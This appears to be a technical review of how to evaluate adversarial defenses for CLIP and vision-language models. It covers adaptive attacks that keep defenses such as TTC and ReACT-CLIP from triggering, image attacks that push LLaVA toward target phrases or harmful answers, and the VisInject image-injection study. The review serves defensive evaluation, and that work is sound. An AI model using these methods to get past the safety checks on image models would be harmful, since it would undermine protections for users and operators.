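An attacker who knows the defense has to average over $\rho$ because they can't predict which noise the defense will draw. They have the same budget as an attacker who targets only plain CLIP, so they can still use any image crafted against plain CLIP. An ideal attack on the whole system is therefore at least as strong as an attack on plain CLIP. A real one may be weaker if its gradients are poor, so testers should keep the results of both attacks.

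The usual terms can hide whether an attack targeted the model alone or the model with its defense. Malik and colleagues call their attacker white-box with respect to CLIP's encoders, which means it has full access to CLIP's weights and gradients but no knowledge of ReACT-CLIP. Naming a strong attack doesn't make the target clear either. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) introduces a test-time defense and reports an average lead of 18.1% over the best earlier method under AutoAttack. Readers need to know whether AutoAttack targeted CLIP alone or CLIP with the defense to interpret that lead.

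The choice of target also makes some comparisons uneven. In Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255, TTC has 39.17% robust accuracy and the fine-tuned model TeCoA has 26.54%. The attacker knew TeCoA's weights, which contain its entire defense, so the attack targeted the whole system. The attacker did not know about TTC, so its 12.6-point lead reflects that ignorance as well as any real advantage.

### Would the attacker know about the defense?

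*R-TPT* gives the main argument for attacking plain CLIP. Few organizations can afford to train such a model, so most choose from a small number of public ones. An attacker can prepare images for those models without knowing who will receive them or what software will process them first. Malik and colleagues add that their defense runs without information about the attacker's budget, so neither side knows the other's settings. They also wanted to compare their results with those for TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and DefendCLIP, whose designers used the same kind of attacker.

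Some attackers probably don't know which defense they face. For example, someone who posts altered photographs online to disrupt any CLIP-based search engine may never learn which defenses the operators use. A test that uses attacks built against plain CLIP measures protection from that person, and it is reasonable to publish the result if it is labeled that way.

But a defense can't rely on secrecy once its code is public, as it is for TTC, R-TPT and ReACT-CLIP. ReACT-CLIP also uses the same settings for every dataset and budget, so an attacker who guesses that an operator uses it can look up the thresholds too. The attacker doesn't even have to be sure. One image can target several possible systems $h_1, h_2, \dots$ at once, with plain CLIP among them:

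$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\left[L(h_{j,\rho}(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

The weights $w_j$ reflect how likely the attacker thinks each system is. Fooling several systems is harder than fooling one, so this uncertainty gives the defender some protection, but a test on plain CLIP can't measure how much.

Withholding the code would not solve the problem, because designs tend to leak. For this reason, cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except its key. The random noise in these defenses is no substitute for a key, because an attacker can average over it.

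Xing and colleagues list adaptive attacks among TTC's limitations, citing the 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, and discuss in an appendix how someone with full access might break TTC. Their main results don't cover such an attacker.

### TTC

TTC first adds random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 to the image and measures the relative movement of its feature:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

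If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. If $\tau$ is lower, it runs its counterattack, which looks for a change $\delta_{\text{ttc}}$ of at most 4/255 per pixel that moves the feature as far as possible from where it started:

$$\delta_{\text{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

The final change is a weighted average of the initial noise and the result of each step. With the standard two steps, the result of the last step has about 87% of the weight. The counterattack has no information about the correct class. It works if moving away from the attacked feature happens to bring the image back toward that class.

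An attacker who knows this procedure can try to keep the counterattack from starting. The altered image has to fool CLIP and also move enough under noise to look clean:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(c(x+\delta),y)+\lambda\min(\tau(x+\delta),\,0.2)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight the attack gives to passing the threshold. Xing and colleagues also tested random noise alone, which is all that TTC applies to an image it considers clean. Robust accuracy with noise alone was 3.86% at 1/255 and 0.06% at 4/255, compared with 39.17% and 20.63% for TTC. If most attacked images could pass the threshold and still fool CLIP, TTC's accuracy would fall close to the noise-only figures. This needs to be tested, because the two goals may conflict within a small budget.

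An attacker could also let the counterattack run and search for images that remain misclassified afterward. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* points to a related weakness in TTC, which computes its counterattack from the corrupted image itself. It also criticizes TTC's all-or-nothing threshold for not adjusting to how badly an image is corrupted.

Croce and colleagues listed the robust accuracy of the underlying model beside that of each defense, which shows how much of the robustness depends on the test-time step. When TTC is applied to plain CLIP, nearly all of it does, because CLIP alone has almost no robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues also ran TTC on the fine-tuned model FARE and raised its robust accuracy from 20.00% to 33.85%. If an informed attacker defeated TTC there, much of FARE's 20% would probably remain.

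### R-TPT

R-TPT makes many randomly altered views of the image, such as crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the text prompts for this one image. An earlier method, TPT, did so by minimizing the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction $\bar p$ over the chosen views $B$. This entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\left[H(p_b)+\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\right]$$

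The KL term measures how far each view's prediction $p_b$ is from the average prediction. The attacked image is often one of the most confident views and distorts the average, so minimizing this term pulls the other views toward the wrong answer. R-TPT drops the KL term and only makes each view's prediction more confident separately.

R-TPT then combines the predictions of all the views. It gives more weight to views whose features are close to those of their nearest neighbors. The original attacked image is usually an outlier and gets a weight near zero.

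R-TPT averages 45.8% robust accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 3.6% for TPT and 41.3% for a baseline called Ensemble, which apparently just averages over altered views. Most of R-TPT's protection therefore seems to come from the views, not from tuning the prompts. An attack that averages gradients over many random views, with the prompts held fixed, would target the protection from the views directly and be fairly easy to write.

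The aircraft results in the same table look wrong. Each of the six methods has exactly the same accuracy with and without an attack, including undefended CLIP at 15.7%. The attack reduced CLIP to below 3% on each of the other seven datasets, and Xing and colleagues measured 0% for CLIP on aircraft at 1/255. The attack probably never altered the aircraft images. Excluding these results raises R-TPT's average to 49.9%, so the error did not inflate the average, but it shows why a tester should first check that an attack works on the undefended model.

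### TAPT and ATAC under their designers' attacks

Some designers have tried to break their own CLIP defenses. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts for each image, as R-TPT does. It makes predictions on several views of the image more confident and uses an alignment loss to bring the image's features closer to precomputed statistics.

The TAPT paper tests two adaptive attacks. The first assumes the attacker knows that the prompts change with the input. It randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the result depends less on one exact version of the model. This is a general method for making adversarial examples work on unfamiliar models, and it doesn't run TAPT. The second attack increases CLIP's classification loss and TAPT's alignment loss together. This is closer to an attack on the whole system, but a complete attack would also have to track how the prompts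 change in response to the altered image.

ATAC gets one direction from each of its five flipped or rotated copies and bases its correction on how well these directions agree. An adaptive attack can try to make them disagree, so that ATAC does not correct the feature, or make them agree on a wrong direction. Su and Balogh report "nontrivial robustness against adaptive attacks", a much more modest claim than ATAC's average of 80.94% against attacks on plain CLIP, part of which came from label leakage.

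An adaptive attack by the defense's own designer is better evidence than no adaptive attack. But the designer has little incentive to keep improving the attack after it fails, and an outsider can judge the attempt only by reading its code.

### Six defenses re-evaluated in 2026

The broadest outside test of these defenses so far is *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It examines six recent test-time defenses for CLIP and finds their reported robustness "substantially overestimated". All six failed under what the paper calls basic adaptive attacks.

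It traces the failures to a shared assumption that clean and attacked images give different values on some measurement. Each defense uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. The values may differ when the attacker ignores the measurement, but an attacker who knows about it can choose images that give misleading values.

The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), exploits this assumption. It doesn't require computing the full gradient of the defense, and testers can combine it with existing attacks to make them stronger. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of test-time defense.

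The abstract does not name the six defenses or give their accuracy before and after the attacks. TTC, DefendCLIP and ATAC all use the kind of measurement it describes, but that doesn't prove they were among the six. ReACT-CLIP is probably too recent to have been included, since Malik and colleagues cite work from June 2026.

The assumption is easier to exploit because the measurements are fragile even without an adaptive attacker. TTC relies on attacked images moving unusually little under weak noise. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses stronger noise, under which attacked images move more than clean ones. The difference between clean and attacked images therefore reverses as the noise increases, and it may not persist when someone designs the images to remove it.

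### ReACT-CLIP's flat curve

ReACT-CLIP's results raise the question most sharply. The table shows accuracy under PGD-10, averaged over 12 datasets, with every attack crafted against plain CLIP.

| Budget | Plain CLIP (%) | AOM (%) | ReACT-CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52 | 50.60 | 65.38 |
| 1/255 | 3.40 | 55.86 | 58.47 |
| 4/255 | 0.07 | 49.62 | 61.04 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 30.83 | 59.92 |
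| 16/255 | 0.02 | 13.33 | 59.83 |
| 24/255 | 0.00 | 7.28 | 58.64 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 | 4.77 | 58.89 |

Malik and colleagues explain the flat curve by the way ReACT-CLIP adjusts its correction to each image. It measures how far the feature moves under weak noise ($d_{\text{low}}$) and under stronger noise ($d_{\text{high}}$), and computes the relative increase:

$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}(x)-d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)}$$

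This ratio tends to rise with the strength of the attack. ReACT-CLIP builds its correction from copies of the image with a noise level of $0.03+0.042\,r(x)$, so a stronger attack tends to trigger a stronger correction. The formula has no upper limit, and Malik and colleagues think this is why the defense still works at 24/255 and 32/255, beyond the budgets they used to calibrate it. They caution that this is an observation about the budgets they tested and not a guarantee.

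Malik and colleagues' own experiments partly support the explanation. The accuracy of DefendCLIP, which uses one fixed noise level for all images, fell from 46.85% at 4/255 to 10.64% at 16/255. But ReACT-CLIP also moves the feature farther, by 2.0 times the distance to the average instead of 1.2. When they ran ReACT-CLIP with DefendCLIP's 1.2, its accuracy at 16/255 was only 40.2%, so the varying noise level explains only part of the gain.

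But this only explains how ReACT-CLIP reverses attacks on plain CLIP. At 4/255, such an attack already fools CLIP on nearly every image, so a larger budget can hardly raise its success rate. The attack pushes the feature further in much the same way, and ReACT-CLIP corrects more strongly. An attacker who knew the defense could use the extra budget for changes that are hard to detect or reverse. If the curve stays flat up to 32/255, an eighth of the full pixel range, the defense therefore needs to be tested against such an attacker.

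The results for longer attacks show the same problem. Malik and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps to check that their results did not depend on a weak ten-step attack. The next table compares PGD-10 and PGD-100 at 4/255 on the nine datasets they used for both. The PGD-10 averages are calculated from their results for each dataset. SS-TPT is another defense that tunes prompts.

| Defense | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Change (points) |
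|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.35 | 31.33 | +7.98 |
| DOC | 33.13 | 43.02 | +9.89 |
| MAC | 33.18 | 48.64 | +15.46 |
| SS-TPT | 36.86 | 41.14 | +4.28 |
| DefendCLIP | 47.96 | 58.02 | +10.06 |
| AOM | 50.90 | 61.07 | +10.17 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 60.28 | 63.67 | +3.39 |

All seven defenses did better against PGD-100 than against PGD-10, even though PGD-100 takes ten times as many steps. If the attack had targeted the defended system, the extra steps should have lowered accuracy or left it about the same. Here, they raised plain CLIP's loss and apparently made the images easier for the defenses to correct. Malik and colleagues note that $r(x)$ was somewhat larger under PGD-100 than PGD-10. A longer attack on plain CLIP therefore can't show that a defense would withstand a stronger attack on the whole system.

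With 100 attack steps at 16/255, ReACT-CLIP averaged 64.25% on these datasets, only 0.34 points below its clean accuracy. On five of the nine, it was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu et al., 2026) also reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images for its defense, DBD. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes contain information about the correct answer, but an attacker who knew the defense would have no reason to supply that information.

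ReACT-CLIP's decision whether to correct an image is an obvious target. It adds $r(x)$ to a second score $J(x)$, which measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when it slightly distorts the image. If the sum $s(x)$ is below 0.7, ReACT-CLIP returns plain CLIP's answer. An attacker can therefore try to fool CLIP while keeping the sum low:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(c(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\max(0,\ s(x+\delta)-0.7)$$

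Of the clean images that CLIP classified correctly, 95.44% fell below the threshold, so the attack usually starts from an image that already passes. At 1/255, 6.76% of attacked images passed even though the attacks did not try to avoid detection. At 16/255, none passed, but those attacks did not try to keep the score down either.

This attack might fail, since fooling CLIP may unavoidably raise the score. Malik and colleagues did not test it. They also used AutoAttack and C&W, which has a different loss, but crafted all of these images against undefended CLIP. The figure of about 60% is good evidence that ReACT-CLIP resists attackers who don't know about it. It is only an upper bound for attackers who do, and the failure of six other defenses is a reason to expect the true value to be much lower.

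### A sequence of tests

The tester should first connect the attack to the defended system, so that the loss is computed from the system's final answer. This may require small code changes, since programs for running a finished model usually turn off gradient calculations to save memory. The tests below are ordered roughly from easy to difficult.

| Test | What the tester does | Code required |
|---|---|---|
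| Larger budgets | Raises ε until accuracy falls to chance | The complete defense and the attack script |
| More steps | Adds steps and new starting points until the result stops changing | The same, with the defended system's loss available at each step |
| Averaging over randomness | Averages gradients over many runs | Every random step, with its exact settings |
| Replacing steps that block gradients | Uses a smooth substitute for the gradient only | The source code and thresholds of those steps |
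| Attacks without gradients | Searches using only the system's outputs | A running copy that returns class scores, or at least labels |

**Larger budgets.** Raising the perturbation budget tests the attack as well as the defense. If accuracy is still above chance when the attack can change each pixel by half its range, as in Sabre's results on MNIST, the attack isn't working, and its results at smaller budgets are weak evidence of robustness.

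Accuracy should fall as the number of attack steps increases, then level off. If it rises, as in the table above, the attack is probably optimizing the wrong objective. The script should keep the image that does the most damage when tested on the defended system, instead of the last one it finds.

**Averaging over randomness.** The tester uses EOT with $K$ runs of the defense at each step. A larger $K$ gives a more reliable direction, so the tester should increase $K$ until accuracy stops falling. The final score should come from random choices that the attack never used, because the image may otherwise work only against the ones used to create it.

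This test takes a lot of compute. ReACT-CLIP runs the image encoder 14 times per image, so an attack with 100 steps and $K=20$ takes 28,000 runs per image, compared with 100 for the same attack on plain CLIP. Testing 1,000 random images would still take 28 million runs, but it would be enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, since the standard error at 60% accuracy is about 1.5 points.

**Replacing steps that block gradients.** ReACT-CLIP's threshold turns the correction fully on or off, so it gives the attack no gradient. The tester can replace it with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around 0.7. For TTC, the simplest approach is to run the real counterattack at each step of the attack but treat its result as a constant when computing the gradient. The same approach works for R-TPT's choice of views and its tuned prompts. The tester should replace only the steps that need it, because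 the original test of Sabre was weakened by replacing more than necessary. The tester should always score the resulting images on the unmodified defense.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. A randomized defense can give different scores for the same image, so the tester should average several queries to judge whether a change helped. If Square Attack succeeds more often than the gradient attack, the gradients are faulty and the tester should recheck the replacements.

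Testers can attack the defense's measurement, as in the TTC and ReACT-CLIP examples above, before running tests that take more compute. This requires only the code for the measurement and its threshold, not a gradient through the full correction. A simpler version requires neither the code nor the threshold. The tester runs PGD on plain CLIP, stops as soon as CLIP gives a wrong answer, and passes the image to the defense. Because the change is no larger than necessary to fool CLIP, it may escape a detector that responds to strong attacks. ReACT-CLIP's detection rate was lowest at 1/255, which suggests that this simpler attack would be a good place to start.

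## Checking defenses of models that generate text

Anyone checking a defense of a generative VLM also has to check how the model's answers were scored. A classifier's answer either matches the correct class or doesn't, but a generative VLM can describe the same photograph correctly in many different sentences, and it can refuse a harmful request, answer it, or do something in between.

### Answers without a single correct label

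For harmless questions, testers compare the model's output with answers people wrote. Captioning tests often use CIDEr, a score for how closely the wording matches several human captions. CIDEr isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. In visual question answering, an answer scores higher if more people gave it.

Robust accuracy then becomes an average of worst scores instead of worst right-or-wrong results. If the model $M$ answers question $q_i$ about image $x_i$, and $s$ compares its answer with the human answers $A_i$, the average is

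$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s\left(M(x_i+\delta,q_i),A_i\right)$$

A real attack again gives only an upper bound.

Many models also pick each word partly at random, so the same image and question can produce different answers. This matters most for harmful requests, because an attacker can ask again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts. A published rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

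### FARE in open generative models

Adversarially fine-tuned encoders are among the easier defenses to check because the whole defense is in the weights, with no filter or threshold to block the attack's gradient. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) released the code and weights for one such encoder, FARE, with their paper *Robust CLIP*. It replaces CLIP's image encoder in two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, and the rest of each model stays unchanged.

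If $f$ is the encoder in training and $f_0$ is the original CLIP encoder, FARE minimizes

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(f,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE uses PGD to search for the altered image $z$ whose feature is farthest from the clean image's original feature, then trains the encoder to bring the two closer. The clean image is also within the budget, so a low loss means that clean features have hardly changed. LLaVA was trained on CLIP's original features, so it can use the new encoder without retraining. TeCoA trains on class labels and doesn't require features to stay close to the originals. On clean ImageNet images, the mean squared distance from the original features was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, with both trained at 4/255.

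Schlarmann and colleagues tested captioning on the COCO and Flickr30k datasets and question answering on VQAv2 and TextVQA. They attacked 500 random images per dataset but measured clean performance on all images. The table gives some results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, again with encoders trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr): clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy (%): clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
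|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE did better than TeCoA on captions. TeCoA's small lead on VQAv2 under attack is within the sampling error for 500 images.

The attack on captions ran in stages:

1. Run 100 steps of APGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, at half precision (16-bit numbers). Do this once for each of the five human captions, each time raising the model's loss on that caption.
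2. After each run, set aside any image whose score is already below a threshold, which was 10 for COCO and 2 for Flickr30k.
3. Attack the remaining images at single precision (32-bit numbers), starting from the most damaging change found so far.

For questions, the evaluators used the five most common human answers, then added single-precision attacks that pushed the model toward a fixed wrong answer, such as "Maybe". Single precision makes the attack stronger but slower, so they saved it for images that had withstood the faster half-precision runs. A tester who stops after those runs will probably get a higher score for the defense.

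### A stronger attack on the same weights

Schlarmann and colleagues also compared this sequence with a single-precision attack that two of them published in 2023. They ran both on 200 images per dataset, using OpenFlamingo at 4/255.

| Attack | COCO, CLIP | COCO, FARE | VQAv2, CLIP | VQAv2, FARE | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 attack | 2.9 | 55.6 | 6.5 | 29.8 | 5 h 8 min |
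| Staged attack | 1.1 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 40 min |

FARE's captioning score would have been more than twice as high under the older attack as under the newer one. Running the older attack on the undefended model first would not have revealed this weakness, since both attacks reduced plain CLIP's score almost to zero. That check can expose a broken attack, but an attack that passes it may still be too weak to test the defended model properly.

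Which model the attack targeted mattered even more. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on COCO images crafted against LLaVA with plain CLIP, but 40.9 when the attack targeted FARE directly.

In another test, the attack tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact phrases, such as false financial advice. With plain CLIP at 2/255, it succeeded 59.3% of the time after 500 steps and every time after 10,000. With FARE trained at 4/255, the 10,000-step attack failed in all 150 attempts at each budget. Schlarmann and colleagues call this complete robustness, but 150 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% for this attack, and a better attack might succeed more often.

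Later results labeled FARE do not always come from these weights. The 20.00% robust accuracy that Xing and colleagues reported for FARE in 2025 apparently came from the smaller ViT-B/32, whereas LLaVA and OpenFlamingo need ViT-L/14. Models with the same method and architecture can also perform very differently. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 with their own settings, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 70.3%, compared with 54.6% for the original weights. A retest should therefore identify the exact weights file.

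### Defenses against harmful requests

For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the judge rules the model's answer harmful. LLaVA with plain CLIP answered 12 of 40 harmful requests when shown a clean image and 24 with an image attacked at 16/255. With FARE, the counts were 13 and 15. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

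A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) examined a fine-tuning defense whose designers had reported that it cut attack success from 90.4% to 0% on one set of harmful requests. The defended models also often refused to caption harmless photographs. A tester should therefore also measure refusals of harmless requests, using the same judge and settings.

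Guo and colleagues also compared two common ways of scoring VLM answers. One looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other uses Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of answers would agree on 90.5% of them, so raw agreement can look impressive when kappa is zero. For keyword matching and Llama Guard, kappa was mostly negative or near zero. A low attack success rate under one method therefore says little about the result under the other.

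Language-model judges agree with one another somewhat better. *PandaGuard* (2025) found moderate agreement among several judges scoring the same outputs. They disagreed more about malware and economic harm than about sexual content or harassment. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which introduces a defense for long conversations, also found only moderate correlations between judges, so it reports results under several. Reporting results this way shows how much they depend on the judge, but it doesn't establish which judge is right.

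### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people, using 6,642 human labels for answers from four open language models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better on average than random guessing. One judge's accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because nearly all of them made the same mistake on some types of request.

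These figures cover only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are probably much easier to classify. The study also tested only text models, without added defenses. But it does show how unreliable a flag can be, since the human labelers judged only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers).

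A judge's false alarms inflate the reported success rate more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent and one flag counts as a success, 100 attempts per request produce a reported success rate of 63%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

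### How judge errors change the reported rate

Two error rates determine how far a judge shifts the result. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true rate})\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through an example with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. Their judge looks for correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same for harmful ones. The table applies these rates to three true attack success rates and adds an invented judge that misses more harmful answers but wrongly flags few harmless ones.

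| True rate | Observed: sensitivity 90%, false positives 30% | Observed: sensitivity 60%, false positives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no defense) | 66% | 36.8% |
| 10% (good defense) | 36% | 7.8% |
| 0% (perfect defense) | 30% | 2% |

With the first judge, even a perfect defense appears to fail 30% of the time, and a drop in the true failure rate from 60% to 10% looks like a drop of 30 points instead of 50. Two papers that used different judges could report failure rates of 36% and 7.8% for the same defense.

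Using the same judge for the defended and undefended models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a defense can change how the model writes and therefore how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful with or without the defense, and the judge flags 90% of those in both cases. If the defended model's shorter answers reduce the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged from 30% to 5%, the measured rate of harmful answers falls from 42% to 22%, although the model is no safer.

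### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label some of the answers, a tester can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

If the first judge flags 36% of answers, the estimated share of harmful answers is (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 10%. The share of harmful answers can differ between the labeled sample and the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. The safest choice is to label answers from the defended model itself, including some that the judge did not flag.

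The correction needs many labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the corrected estimate's uncertainty that combines the errors from the test and from the labeled sample. With 500 test answers and human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the 10% estimate has a margin of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the margin is still about 8 points. In this example, labeling more harmless answers would help more than labeling more harmful ones, because nearly all the uncertainty from the labeled sample comes from the false-positive rate.

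If sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in either rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected rates can become unstable with few labels. It adds that checking a judge's quality can reveal an unreliable comparison but can't fully repair one made with a poor judge.

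### Why results on closed models expire

A tester can keep a copy of LLaVA's weights and run the same model years later. A closed model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can change it without changing its name. The provider may also filter requests or answers, so a tester who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. If rerunning a test on a closed model gives a different result, the original result could have been wrong, or the system could have changed.

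Providers also retire model versions. On June 6, 2024, OpenAI notified developers that it would shut down gpt-4-vision-preview, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on December 6 that year. After that date, nobody outside OpenAI could rerun experiments on that model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. It also reports that sending harmful requests for judging often led to account suspensions, which could interrupt a test and bias the results toward the requests already completed.

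When the judge is a closed model, an update to it can change a defense's measured success rate even if the defense's weights have not changed. Testers can avoid this by using an open judge with fixed weights. Otherwise, they should record the judge's exact version, the date, the prompt and the settings, and save every answer and judgment.

### VisInject's stored judgments

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) released these records for an attack on four small open VLMs. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one about a clean image and the other about an altered version. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated how much the answer had changed and whether it contained the content the attacker wanted.

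The attack's success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. By a simple text comparison, 66.4% of answers changed, but only 50 of them (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's target, and only two contained the target phrase. Another team can use the saved answers to apply its own definition without running the VLMs again.

The release includes the judge's full prompt and settings, along with 4,475 stored judgments. These cover all the pairs because some pairs are identical. Each judgment has a digital fingerprint computed from the prompt, the judge's name, the question, the target phrase and the two answers. If someone changes any of these, the fingerprint no longer matches. A script recalculates the published results from the stored judgments in about 30 seconds, without access to DeepSeek.

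This replay confirms that the results follow from the stored judgments, but it doesn't check whether those judgments are right. Liu and Lao also report rerunning the judge, which agreed with the stored judgments on about 95% of pairs. The remaining 5% would be about 330 pairs, far more than the 50 that contained target-related content. Most disagreements were between neighboring ratings, but the overall agreement rate doesn't measure how stable the count of 50 is.

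The saved answers also cast doubt on one of the paper's main conclusions. BLIP-2 gave the same answer with and without the attack in all 2,205 of its pairs, and Liu and Lao suggest that its architecture may protect it. But they report in their appendix that BLIP-2 merely repeated the question for both images, so its unchanged answers aren't useful evidence of robustness. Without BLIP-2, the share of changed answers rises from 66.4% to over 99%.

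The weakest part of the release is the check on the judge, DeepSeek. Its judgments were compared with labels from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, although Liu and Lao describe the labeler as human. The two models agreed fairly well on whether the target content appeared, with a kappa of 0.77 on 110 pairs, but they could still make the same mistakes. DeepSeek had no false positives in this sample by Claude's labels. With roughly 100 negative cases, though, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be enough to account for all 50 positive judgments. Liu and Lao released those 50 pairs, so people can settle this by reading them.

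Liu and Lao also tried one altered image on GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and report that the attack failed. They did not keep the transcript, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify this result from their release.

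## Rebuilding a defense independently and judging the result

If authors release no usable code, a tester has to rebuild the defense from the paper. This takes longer than running existing code, and a disappointing result is harder to interpret because the rebuild may contain a mistake. Rebuilding can be worthwhile even when working code exists, because it also tests whether the paper describes the defense completely. For example, a rebuild of Sabre from the paper would have lacked the rounding step.

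### What the paper has to state

A paper needs to give every operation in order, with the numbers each one uses. ReACT-CLIP comes close. Malik and colleagues print the whole procedure as an algorithm and give the noise levels, the number of noisy copies, the strength of the correction and the threshold. They also explain that they calibrated the correction by attacking Caltech256 images at four budgets, finding the noise level that gave the best accuracy at each, and fitting a straight line to the four points. A second team can use the published line or repeat the calibration to check it.

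The algorithm and the setup description list the image distortions used to compute the score $J(x)$ (a mild random affine transformation, such as a small shift or rotation, then blur, noise and color changes) but not their ranges. They also don't specify the base of the logarithm in $J(x)$. The base matters because the threshold is fixed at 0.7, and base 2 gives a score 44% larger than the natural logarithm does.

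An experiment in the paper shows roughly how much this matters. When Malik and colleagues added $J(x)$ to a rule that had used only the noise ratio $r(x)$, and raised the threshold to match, clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by 4.7 points. At larger budgets, robust accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. A team that guesses the distortions slightly wrong should therefore still come close to the published results at 4/255 and above, but the wrong guess could easily cause a gap of a few points at 1/255.

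A defense based on adversarial fine-tuning is harder to rebuild because it also requires the same training data, schedule and settings. Even with all of these, the rebuild tests the training method, not the published weights.

### AOM rebuilt from DefendCLIP's code

Malik and colleagues needed results for AOM, the defense that Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They took DefendCLIP's code and switched off its gate, the rule that decides whether to correct an image, rather than running an AOM release. They say both defenses use the same noise level and correction strength, so without the gate the code should correct every image as AOM does.

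Switching off the gate is a good test of its effect because nothing else changes. Without the gate, clean accuracy fell from 62.70% to 50.60%, while robust accuracy rose from 47.42% to 55.86% at a budget of 1/255 and by only about 2.7 points at each larger budget.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the original AOM. Tong and colleagues report that it improved robust accuracy by 9.77% on average across 16 datasets. Malik and colleagues used 12 datasets and attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly, so their figures can't confirm or refute that claim. The copy may also differ from the original in details such as the prompts, and it contains any bugs in DefendCLIP's code. Tong and colleagues promised in their abstract to release their code, which would be the best way to check the copy.

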